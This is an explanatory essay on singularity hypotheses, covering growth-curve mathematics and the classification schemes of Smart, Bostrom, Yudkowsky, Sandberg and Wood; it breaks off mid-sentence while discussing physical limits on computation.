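# Types of singularity hypothesis and what each assumes about change and information

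## What a singularity is, and the growth curves behind the idea

A singularity hypothesis is any claim that accelerating change leads to a transition after which earlier patterns, or the models built on them, no longer hold. The change is usually technological, and many versions since the 1960s center on machines that match and then surpass human intelligence. The versions disagree about what speeds up, how fast, whether some quantity becomes infinite on a definite date, and whether anyone today can foresee what comes afterwards. Writers have sorted them into types such as accelerating change, intelligence explosion and prediction horizon.

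The word "singularity" entered the subject through a memorial article for John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote the article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on.

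Much later writing rests on that one sentence, which is weak support. Ulam was paraphrasing and did not specify which of the two men used the word. The sentence was already in the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, with a note that the text was "written in haste" (letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). The sentence does not mention computers or artificial intelligence. Von Neumann's own published worry was rather different and did not involve anything going to infinity. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into an absolute limit, which was the geographical and political room available on Earth, not technology itself.

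### Three borrowed meanings

The singularity hypotheses draw on at least three earlier technical meanings of "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or an equation is no longer well-behaved, most simply because it goes to infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. The solution to an equation for change over time can also start at a finite value and go to infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

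Recent examples come from fluid flow. Mathematicians at the AI company OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Two months later, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, announced proofs of blow-up with no outside force acting on the fluid. These results don't imply that water in a pipe will reach infinite speed, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, while real fluids consist of molecules.

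The second meaning comes from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and refers to a place where a physical theory fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. The usual test is whether spacetime contains a path that stops short, so that an observer following it would have no spacetime left to move through after a finite time. Physicists have not agreed on a strict definition or on what singularities signify. Many take them as a sign that general relativity is breaking down, while others hope for radically new phenomena. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* uses the word in a similar sense, for a point "where our old models must be discarded".

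The third meaning is an abrupt change of state, as when water freezes. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted population and economic data with curves that run to infinity at a critical date, but denied that the real quantities would ever become infinite. They treated a singularity as an idealisation that signals a coming change of regime, comparable to a phase transition in physics, and expected the finite size of the real system to round off the curve near that date.

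These meanings often occur together, since an infinity in a model is a fairly good sign that the model fails somewhere nearby. But a society can change abruptly without any infinity in the equations, and a forecast can fail for other reasons, such as bad data. Ulam's sentence fits the second and third meanings and doesn't require the first. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg complains that the word has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

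### One equation, three kinds of growth

Most of the curves in this subject come from a single equation:

dx/dt = g·x^φ

Here x is whatever is growing, dx/dt is how fast it grows, g is a positive constant that sets the pace, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly x feeds back into its own growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses A for x and r for φ. Johansen and Sornette write the exponent as 1 + δ, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write it as 1 + ε. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, g·x^(φ−1). The shape of the growth curve depends on whether that rate falls, holds steady or rises as x gets bigger.

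When **φ is below 1**, the proportional growth rate falls as x grows. With φ = 0, x grows in a straight line, and with φ = ½ it grows as the square of time. Even with φ = 0.999, x grows only as t^1000, which any exponential eventually overtakes.

**When φ equals 1**, the proportional growth rate is constant at g, so x grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time of about 0.69/g. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and doubles about every 70 years.

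**If φ is above 1**, the proportional growth rate rises as x rises, and x passes every finite level before a fixed date. If x equals x₀ at t = 0, that date is t = 1/((φ−1)·g·x₀^(φ−1)). The date exists however slightly φ exceeds 1. With g and x₀ both equal to 1, x becomes infinite at t = 1,000 if φ is 1.001 and at t = 1 if φ is 2.

If φ = 2 and g = 1, then dx/dt = x². Rearranging gives dx/x² = dt, and integrating both sides gives −1/x = t + C. If x = 1 at t = 0, then C = −1, so 1/x = 1 − t and x = 1/(1 − t). This is hyperbolic growth, and the infinity at t = 1 is a finite-time singularity.

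Logistic growth has an extra factor that slows growth more as x nears a ceiling K: dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K). In the table, all three curves start at 1 with g = 1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Time t | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Exponential | Hyperbolic (φ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.15 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.72 | infinite |
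| 2 | 4.51 | 7.39 | no valid value |
| 5 | 9.43 | 148 | no valid value |
| 10 | 10.00 | 22,026 | no valid value |

Someone with rough measurements up to t = 0.5 could hardly tell the logistic curve from the exponential one. The logistic curve doesn't reach its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, until about t = 2.2. The hyperbola grows modestly up to t = 0.5, and nearly all of its growth comes close to t = 1. After t = 1 its formula gives negative numbers (−1 at t = 2), which make no sense for a population or a stock of knowledge.

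Johansen and Sornette derive hyperbolic growth from logistic growth by letting the ceiling rise with the population. They reason that technological progress accompanies population growth and raises the number of people the Earth can support. If the ceiling rises fast enough to stay well above the population, it never slows growth much, and the equation becomes the hyperbolic case, where φ is above 1.

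Sandberg quotes economists who accept only exponential growth as plausible, because knowledge would become infinite at a future date if φ exceeded 1, and would have been zero at some finite date in the past if φ were below 1. Sandberg replies that this argument assumes one very simple equation holds for all time. That reply seems right, since a hyperbola can fit a stretch of history well and fail later, just as an exponential can. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes the infinity will actually happen. Li and colleagues report that the makers of a recent model of AI progress similarly treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down.

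### When doubling times add up to a finite date

The same contrast shows up in plain arithmetic. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined computers whose speed doubles every two years, and then supposed that AI programs running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Once the machines are twice as fast, the designers are too, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after takes six months. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion. The total time is

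2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

To see why, call the sum S. The terms after the first add up to half of S, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024 and take 3.996 years, and infinitely many fit before the fourth year ends. The sequence lies exactly on the hyperbola above with time stretched fourfold, since x = 1/(1 − t) doubles first in ½ a unit of time, then in ¼, then in ⅛.

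If the doubling time stays at two years, a quantity doubles ten times in twenty years. In a thousand years it grows by a factor of 2^500, a number with 151 digits, but it is still finite then and at every later date.

Felten therefore says that a literal singularity requires doubling times that shrink to zero, but they must also shrink fast enough. Doubling times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on approach zero, yet their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. Ord shows that a class of curves behaves this way. If dx/dt = x·log(x), for instance, x grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential, but remains finite at every date.

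Solomonoff's sum also assumes that one round of improvement can take as little time as anyone likes. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, and proves that if this has any minimum above zero, no finite-time singularity can occur, no matter how much each round contributes. Li and colleagues reach a matching result for models with a fixed delay.

Felten doubts that faster-than-exponential growth matters much in practice, since "virtually nothing" in nature or society shows it over time. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that almost every measure of human output has grown this way over long periods. Population growth rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano did not expect the rise to continue indefinitely, but thought the real question was whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year. Growth that fast would fit most people's idea of a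 singularity without ever becoming infinite.

### Bits, computation and usefulness

In many of the hypotheses, x stands for something related to information, a connection von Neumann had already made. In a passage of the 1955 essay reproduced on organism.earth, he equates better control of machines with better communication of information, and calls progress in this area "explosive".

A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Three bits settle a choice among eight, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives. Computation is the step-by-step transformation of information according to rules, such as adding two numbers digit by digit. The substrate is the physical material that holds the information and carries out the steps, such as silicon in a chip or neurons in a brain. Some hypotheses require that the same computation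 can run on different substrates. Brain emulation, which Chalmers discusses as a route to human-level AI, would simulate a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour on other hardware.

It matters which property of an information system is growing. One property is the amount of information it stores, in bits, which physics limits. Sandberg cites a limit due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, which is about 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. Any curve that sends the stored information of a finite object to infinity must therefore fail at some point. Another property is processing speed, in operations per second. Doubling it gives the same answers in half the time, so Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence.

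Usefulness for a purpose is harder to measure than bits or operations because, like intelligence, it has no agreed unit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the "order" of information to mean how well it fits a purpose, which in biological evolution is survival. A disk full of recorded coin tosses can hold as many bits as a disk full of working engineering drawings, and reading either disk faster doesn't change how useful its contents are.

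### What grows, and by what law

Whether chess programs have improved exponentially depends on the quantity measured. In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten observed that their ratings rose in a nearly straight line over more than thirty years while their computing power grew exponentially. Felten took this as a reason to doubt that exponential inputs bring exponential intelligence. Ord points out that the Elo rating, the standard scale for chess players, is logarithmic. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so the same programs improved exponentially in odds and linearly in points, and neither scale is the true one.

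Taking the logarithm of an exponential curve turns it into a straight line, but a quantity that goes to infinity on some date still does so after its logarithm is taken. Other rescalings can remove the infinity. Ord imagines a system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity on some date. The share of tasks it gets right reaches 100% on that date, which is not paradoxical.

Even writers who agree on which quantity is growing need to state the law of growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers two reasonable definitions of an explosion in AI software: the growth rate rises at a sustained proportional rate, or the level of technology becomes infinite in finite time. In that paper's model, the same conditions produce both. In Ord's example of x·log(x), only the first occurs.

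A classification of singularity hypotheses therefore has to state what grows in each one and by what law. I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The quantity that grows is intelligence, but his argument doesn't specify the law. The claim that computing capacity doubles every 18 months specifies both. A chart of chip speeds can confirm or refute that claim, but whether it bears on Good's argument at all depends on how speed turns into intelligence, which no growth equation can establish.

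## The main classifications and how each one sorts

John Smart made two of the six main classifications of singularity hypotheses, and Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and David Wood made one each. They sort hypotheses by academic field, by how much a hypothesis assumes, by what it claims or by how people use the word "singularity", so people can give one hypothesis several labels while agreeing on the facts. None of the six sorts mainly by what grows and what law the growth follows.

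### Sorting by field

Smart is a systems theorist who started SingularityWatch.com in 1999. According to Edge's *John Smart*, it was the first website to explore accelerating change across all disciplines. In May 2003 Smart gave a talk to about thirty people in a Stanford student residence, and one slide listed six types of singularity. Chou (2003), in *Understanding the Singularity*, wrote up the talk from the audience. These are a listener's notes, not Smart's own text. Chou copied some passages from Smart's website and filled gaps from a booklet that came with an audio version, so any one line may differ from what Smart said that evening. The list runs:

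- Mathematical: equations that lead to infinities, with the physicist Karl Schwarzschild as the example
- Physical: discontinuities, as in phase transitions
- Cosmological: black holes, white holes and Big Bangs
- Computational: the universe as a computing system
- Developmental: a convergent process of accelerating change
- Technological: effective machine consciousness

Smart sorts the types by the field each meaning belongs to. The mathematical, physical and cosmological types are close to the meanings borrowed from mathematics and physics, and they involve no forecasts about technology. They also overlap. Schwarzschild's solution to Einstein's equations contains an infinity at the centre of a black hole, so the formula fits the mathematical type and the black hole fits the cosmological type.

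Smart's mathematical type is narrower than Vinge's analogy. In the *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, and added that nothing has to become infinite there.

The computational type is a view of what the universe is, and it predicts a transition only with a further assumption. The developmental and technological types both predict a transition, and they are compatible. Smart's slides put the technological singularity at about 2060, when AI systems would claim to be self-aware, and the developmental singularity some time later.

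According to Chou's notes, futurists who say "singularity" usually mean the technological singularity, which combines at least seven concepts. One is the arrival of AI that can compete with humans. The notes trace a second, discontinuity, to physical singularities and a third, unknowability, to "computational-cognitive" ones. The other four come from the developmental singularity, which the notes describe as a convergent, hierarchical, instantaneous and reproductive process. The notes don't explain these four words, but elsewhere in the talk Smart asked whether intelligent life is making a local black hole that will "bounce" into a new universe, which is presumably what "reproductive" refers to.

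The list of seven is useful as a warning, but it has problems. "Computational" means that the universe is a computer in the list of six, but has to do with unknowability in the list of seven. These ideas are different because people might foresee much of what a computer-like universe will do, and could still be surprised by a universe that isn't a computer. It is also odd that four of the seven concepts come from Smart's own hypothesis. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't need hierarchy or reproduction, and few people who worry about it would consider them part of the idea.

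### Sorting by how much is assumed

Smart's other scheme sets out three models of how the universe as a whole changes. It appears in his chapter *Evo Devo Universe?* in *Cosmos and Culture* (Dick and Lupisella, 2009), a collection in NASA's history series. "Evo devo" is short for evolutionary development, a branch of biology that studies how evolution and the growth of organisms affect each other. Biologists write "evo-devo", and Smart leaves out the hyphen to distinguish his "speculative philosophy and systems theory" from their science.

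The broadest model, the informational computational universe, treats the universe as an information-processing system that intelligent cultures may help to guide for a while. The evo devo universe adds that the universe evolves unpredictably and also develops, like an embryo, along a statistically predictable path. The developmental singularity adds an end point, a computing system resembling a black hole, which intelligent systems will reach very soon by cosmic standards.

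Smart compares the models to nested Russian dolls. Each later model is a subset of the one before, and each is more speculative and less well grounded. Any universe that fits the developmental singularity also fits the two broader models, so the developmental singularity can't be more probable than either of them. For example, if the broadest model has a 50% chance of being true, and each later model has a 50% chance if the one before it is true, their probabilities are 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

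Because the models are nested, all three would fail if physicists found that information isn't fundamental in the way the broadest model requires. If they found that it is, the black-hole-like computer would be only slightly better supported, because almost everything distinctive about it comes from the later steps. Smart thinks all three models can yield testable implications, though each may need more mathematics first.

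These are models of the universe, and the chapter doesn't present them as a revision of the six types from the Stanford talk. The developmental singularity is in both schemes, and the broadest model resembles the talk's computational type. The mathematical, physical and cosmological types aren't among the models. Neither is the technological singularity, though the chapter's introduction mentions it as something "some scholars foresee", a time when leading computers may match or surpass human culture in intelligence and autonomy. As Smart describes them, the two broader models don't include a point at which earlier patterns stop holding, so by themselves they aren't singularity hypotheses.

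### Sorting by claim and argument

Bostrom's classification, the earliest of the six, came out of an attempt to make Vinge's concept of the singularity more precise. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the concept for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion ran for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

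Bostrom, a philosopher, commented that "the singularity" could refer to at least three things. Verticality is a time when technology develops extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of intelligence greater than human intelligence. Unpredictability is a point beyond which people today can foresee almost nothing.

The three claims can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition of a singularity. Suppose technology advances very rapidly and superintelligence arrives, but people had predicted the results fairly well. One could then say either that no singularity happened, or that one did and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered the choice purely verbal, but wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another.

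Bostrom expected nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, because complex machines would still be hard to design and the changeover would take several years. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still bring a singularity, since important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. Both judgments depend on speed, so Bostrom seems to have relied on Verticality in his own use of the word.

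Vinge's (1998) reply, in *Singularity*, instead reduced the idea to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This version omits verticality. It keeps unpredictability in a much weaker form, because something can be harder to understand than the steam engine was without being impossible to understand.

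In the same discussion, the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported another three-part division, by Sandberg: Transcension, in which people become something more than human and unknowable; the Inflexion Point, where progress starts to slow; and the Wall or Prediction Horizon. Only the last closely matches one of Bostrom's claims. In the later overview of models, Sandberg used a different grouping (accelerating change, prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence) and credited Bostrom with noting it first.

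Verticality concerns how fast technology is changing at a given moment, while accelerating change concerns how that speed rises over time. Technological change could accelerate for centuries without becoming extremely fast. Superintelligence is an outcome, and an intelligence explosion is one way to reach it. Human engineers might also reach it through slow, steady work, with no feedback loop.

The AI writer Yudkowsky turned the three groups into schools of thought in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Each school has a core claim and a strong claim, so the post sorts first by argument and then by how strong the claim is.

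The core claim of Accelerating Change is that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through, which is too little because technological change leads to faster change. The strong claim is that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil and Smart as advocates, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark.

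The Event Horizon school, for which Yudkowsky names only Vinge, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Its core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will be different in kind and much stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent. For example, a person who could always tell where the chess computer Deep Blue would move would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

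Yudkowsky puts Good and himself in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with better brain–computer interfaces would probably design still better ones. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits. The growth need not follow a smooth exponential.

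Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Kurzweil and Vinge could therefore agree on much and still disagree sharply about whether anyone can predict when future developments will happen.

Yudkowsky counts an idea as a school only if its premises are separate from its conclusions. He uses this test to exclude the Inflection Point, which the Extropians' FAQ had defined as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. He asks what makes that moment interesting apart from its definition. The objection works against a bare definition, but Sandberg supplies the missing argument. He reasons that if the number of useful facts about nature is limited, new ones become harder to find as fewer remain, and knowledge follows a logistic curve. The test also excludes what Yudkowsky calls Apocalyptism, the vague impression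 that some nerds expect something huge to happen.

Yudkowsky adds that the Event Horizon is the original meaning, because Vinge coined the word. Vinge popularized it, but Ulam's sentence appeared 25 years before Vinge first used the term, in a 1983 essay.

### Sorting by usage

Sandberg's overview is closer to a dictionary. It collects nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature, with a letter and usually some proponents for each:

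- **A. Accelerating change.** Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Proponents: Kurzweil, Smart.
- **B. Self-improving technology.** Better technology speeds up the development of new technology. Proponent: the computer scientist Gary Flake.
- **C. Intelligence explosion.** Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop. Proponents: Good, Yudkowsky.
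- **D. Emergence of superintelligence.** Proponent: the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called.
- **E. Prediction horizon.** Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. Proponent: Vinge.
- **F. Phase transition.** Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when artificial minds succeed humanity. Proponents: Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen.
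- **G. Complexity disaster.** Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes how the system behaves. Proponents: Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West.
- **H. Inflexion point.** Large-scale growth is logistic, and the singularity is the moment when it turns from speeding up to slowing down. Proponents: the Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis.
- **I. Infinite progress.** The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think this plausible.

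The meanings can overlap, and many writers combine them. A, B and C are processes, D is an event, E is a limit on what people can know, and H is a point on a curve. Some meanings don't specify a growth law. Meaning A, for example, covers both exponential and faster growth, so two people who accept it may expect very different things by 2100.

Sandberg uses the letters to label eighteen models and groups of empirical studies. A appears on fourteen of them and C on none. The section on Vinge's essay is labelled A, B and I, even though Sandberg describes the essay's argument as restating Good's intelligence explosion. Sandberg noticed a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field. Ord's 2026 paper on the dynamics of such explosions is one of several later attempts to build such models.

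Sandberg adds two axes to capture some important differences that the nine meanings miss. The first is whether a singularity is local, with one system or a small group pulling ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole economy changing together. The second is the speed of the transition, which might happen on the timescale of computer operation, hardware development, human life or history.

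The axes separate cases that share a letter. If an AI system redesigned itself over a weekend while the rest of the world carried on as before, that would be a local intelligence explosion on something like a computer's timescale. If thousands of firms used AI systems to build better ones over ten years, the feedback loop would be similar but global, and slow enough for governments to hold elections during it. Sandberg would classify both as C, though they would need quite different preparations.

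People also disagree about which aspect of the singularity matters. Sandberg lists four candidates: the point or event itself, its uniqueness in history, the process as a whole and the long historical trend. Someone interested in the trend, for example, may not care whether it ends in a sudden event.

In the Transpolitica chapter *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood also starts from how the word is used, and distinguishes four current senses. At Singularity University, a training organisation, it means little more than the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography did with film. Kurzweil uses it for a simultaneous disruption of every part of life. In a third sense, which Wood traces to Alan Turing in 1951, AI systems displace humans as the most intelligent beings on the planet. The fourth sense, Vinge's, emphasises that the future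 becomes unknowable.

The scope widens from one industry to all of human life and then to humanity's place among intelligent beings, but Vinge's sense doesn't fit this progression. Wood admits that it has much in common with the displacement of humans by AI, but distinguishes the two because Vinge allows more routes to superhuman intelligence, including networks of computers, brain–computer interfaces and biological improvements to the brain.

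Wood's preferred definition combines parts of these. It requires an unprecedented break in human history, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans as the trigger, a duration of at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Wood treats all four parts as important, which partly answers the verbal question Bostrom had put to Vinge. It also makes the definition strict, since a complete takeover by AI systems would not count as a singularity if it took thirty years.

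Wood rejects a further definition of the singularity as the moment when an AI becomes self-aware. Wood argues that the risks and opportunities come from greater capability, and that an AI can improve its own design without conscious thought. This conflicts with Smart's talk, which described the technological type only as "effective machine consciousness."

### The schemes side by side

Each row of the table groups types that express roughly the same idea. A dash means the scheme has no such type, not that its author denies the idea.

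| Idea | Smart's talk | Smart's chapter | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Sandberg | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever faster change | part of Developmental | part of the evo devo universe | Verticality | Accelerating Change | A, B | Kurzweil's sense |
| Minds beyond the human level | Technological | – | Superintelligence | Intelligence Explosion | C, D | Displacement by AI |
| Limits on foresight | one of the seven concepts | – | Unpredictability | Event Horizon | E | Vinge's sense |
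| Abrupt change of state | Physical | – | – | – | F | – |
| Infinity in the equations | Mathematical | – | – | – | I | – |
| Universe as information processor | Computational | Informational computational universe | – | – | – | – |
| Convergence on dense computation | Developmental | Developmental singularity | – | – | – | – |
| Universe that evolves and develops | – | Evo devo universe | – | – | – | – |
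| Black holes, white holes, Big Bangs | Cosmological | – | – | – | – | – |
| Crisis of complexity | – | – | – | – | G | – |
| Turning point of a logistic curve | – | – | – | considered and rejected | H | – |
| Disruption of one industry | – | – | – | – | – | Singularity University's sense |

Some of the matches are only analogies. Smart's physical type covers real phase transitions, while Sandberg's meaning F applies the idea to societies and species. The cosmological type matches none of Sandberg's nine meanings, but one of his footnotes covers a loosely related idea, the physicist Frank Tipler's prediction that a collapsing universe would reach a state of infinite information. Sandberg mentions it as a possible exception to the rule that nobody believes in infinite progress.

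Yudkowsky and Sandberg both list Smart as an advocate of accelerating change, but neither of Smart's own schemes has a separate type for it. The Stanford talk treats accelerating change as part of the developmental singularity, a type that no other writer's scheme includes. Readers who know Smart only through the other classifications would probably expect views much like Kurzweil's, and wouldn't learn that black holes are part of Smart's hypothesis.

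Recent philosophers have often used the term for only one of these types. David Thorstad reserves "singularity hypothesis" for the idea that self-improving AI will bring a fundamental discontinuity, after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. He names Chalmers, Bostrom, Good and Solomonoff among the defenders of this narrower version. Even if their arguments fail, technological change could still be accelerating, and the universe could still be heading for ever denser computation, as Smart proposes.

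## Computational singularities: the universe and its machines as information processors

"Computational singularity" has at least four meanings, three of them from John Smart. Two of these appear in Chou's notes on the Stanford talk. One is the universe as a computing system, and the other is the "computational-cognitive" sense, which concerns unknowability.

Smart presumably used "computational-cognitive" to mean a limit on what one mind can compute about a greater one. His own view of that limit is unclear. In *What is the Singularity?* (2001), which shares only its title with Wood's chapter, Smart disagrees with people who say that events after the singularity must be incomprehensible to present-day humans. But later in the piece, he expects that biological humans won't meaningfully understand the computer-driven world unless they become something more than human.

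The 2001 piece also uses "the coming computational Singularity" for machines that design better machines, which Good described in 1965. Smart expected it 20 to 140 years after 2001 and described it as the point when technological change becomes effectively instantaneous by human standards.

In everyday use, a computational singularity means runaway growth in computing power, whatever that power is used for. This is the easiest of the four meanings to check, because people can count operations per second. A singularity in one sense also doesn't guarantee one in another. Chip makers could run out of improvements next year even if the whole universe is a computer, and computing power could grow a millionfold without producing a machine able to design its successor.

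### The informational computational universe

Smart developed the idea of a computing universe in his chapter for Dick and Lupisella. The informational computational universe hypothesis is the broadest of his three nested models there. His formal definition is loose, covering any set of provisional models of information and computation that might prove fundamental and predictive, and constrain physical processes.

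Smart then lists nine claims that he considers especially important. Two come from logic. The first is the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that a universal computer can carry out any physically computable process. The second is Kurt Gödel's result that formal systems contain truths they cannot prove. Smart extends this to physical computers, concluding that no computer can know everything, even about itself. Most of the other claims are about life and mind, including that the universe must have properties that let life develop, that intelligence must emerge and persist, that improvements in knowledge drive culture, and that the universe builds a hierarchy of complex systems whose leading members increasingly influence it. In the last claim, Smart accepts that observers see a biased sample of possible universes, but denies that this invalidates every argument based on the observers'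 existence.

These claims are not equally well supported. Gödel proved a theorem that would hold even in a universe without life, while nobody has shown that intelligence had to emerge. As Smart words it, the Church–Turing thesis covers only physically computable processes and leaves open whether all physical processes are computable. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) assumes that everything in nature is computable, including the human mind, but adds that his arguments seldom depend on this assumption.

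The hypothesis rests on the premise that information shapes physical change. On a modest reading this is plainly true, since genomes direct the growth of bodies and drawings direct the building of bridges. Smart mainly offers evidence of this kind, observing that minds affect matter more pervasively as they become more complex. On a bolder reading, information is more basic than matter. *Introduction: does information matter?* summarises a chapter in which the physicist Paul Davies explores this view, placing information first, then the laws of physics, then matter. Smart doesn't choose between the two readings, and says that science can't yet settle whether information and mind are just special arrangements of space, time, energy and matter. The modest reading is enough for forecasts about technology, because a better chip design can lead to better chips whether or not silicon is ultimately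 made of information.

Physics gives some support for describing the universe as a computer, but less than it first seems. Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* starts from the principle that all physical systems register and process information. On one interpretation of his results, every particle registers at least one bit, and particles perform elementary operations whenever they interact. Lloyd presents this interpretation as optional. A stronger claim is that the universe is fundamentally a universal machine of the kind Alan Turing described in 1936. The chapter *Is the whole universe a computer?* distinguishes two versions of that theory and concludes that nobody knows whether it is true.

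Smart does not define information or computation because, he says, neither has a commonly accepted general theory. His examples of what information produces range from the reduction of uncertainty to physical law, meaning and human consciousness. The lack of definitions is a serious problem, because a system can hold many bits but little meaning.

Without a definition of information, evidence for one sense of the word can be mistaken for evidence for another. Physicists can reasonably say that particles register bits, but this gives no reason to think that intelligence is central to the universe. The lack of a definition also weakens Smart's reasons for treating information as fundamental. He argues that information and its products have grown unusually smoothly over cosmic history, and that their production is among the few processes that have kept accelerating for the last six billion years.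 Nobody can check whether a quantity has grown smoothly without knowing how to measure it. Smart calls the hypothesis "unsatisfyingly vague" and presents it as a starting point for his narrower models.

### Moving to a new substrate

Predictions depend most on the claim that information processing moves to a new substrate whenever the old one reaches its limit. Smart's 2001 piece uses this claim to answer the objection that growth in information processing should level off. Living populations grow along S-shaped curves because they run out of resources, and engineers expected to reach a limit on shrinking circuits in about 2010. Smart called such arguments "astonishingly irrelevant". He argued that information processing is "matter-independent" because each successive system has needed less space, energy and material per computation, a trend he later named STEM compression.

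His clearest example is the digital computer, which went through five technologies in a century: mechanical, electromechanical, vacuum tube, transistor and integrated circuit. Each had limits, but computing kept getting faster. Smart gave a more general reason in the Stanford talk. According to Chou, he named two causes of slowing growth in living systems, a shortage of resources within a niche and competition from similar species. He seems to have thought that computation avoids shortages because it needs fewer and fewer resources, and avoids competition because a new kind of computing system has no rivals of similar complexity.

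The chapter in Dick and Lupisella extends the pattern to all of cosmic history, with five substrates: physics, chemistry, biology, society and technology. Smart argues that each eventually runs out of novelty. Stars long ago stopped producing new elements useful for building complexity. Animals have evolved no new body plans since the early Cambrian, some 550 million years ago, and new families of marine animals now appear much more slowly than they did then, except in bursts after mass extinctions. He thinks technology is only at the start of its S-curve.

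This evidence doesn't quite fit the claim. A count of body plans measures how many new forms appear, but it is a poor measure of how well animals process information. Fish and humans share a basic body plan, but their brains differ enormously. The timing doesn't fit either. Smart notes that stars made most of the elements needed for life long before they exhausted the possible elements, so in that case the next substrate didn't depend on the old one reaching its limit.

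The number of substrates also differs between versions. The 2001 piece lists five: atoms, genes, neurons, ideas and technology. The talk had eight, the last being an "AI-hyperconscious" substrate that didn't exist. The chapter returns to five but divides them differently. The pattern may still be real, but nobody could use it to estimate when the next shift is due. It also has a selection problem, because a list of successful transitions leaves out any systems that reached a limit and stayed there.

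The argument is weakest where it uses the term "matter-independent". A computation that can move from relays to transistors doesn't depend on relays, but it still needs some physical hardware and is subject to physical limits. Smart had accepted this by 2009, when he wrote that acceleration "cannot continue forever in a universe of finite physical resources".

### How much room physics leaves

Some limits on computing are specific to a technology, such as the heat given off by vacuum tubes. Others follow from the laws of physics and the amount of energy available, so changing the substrate can't remove them. These physical limits apply separately to memory, erasure and speed.

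The limit on **memory** is the Bekenstein bound. A system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

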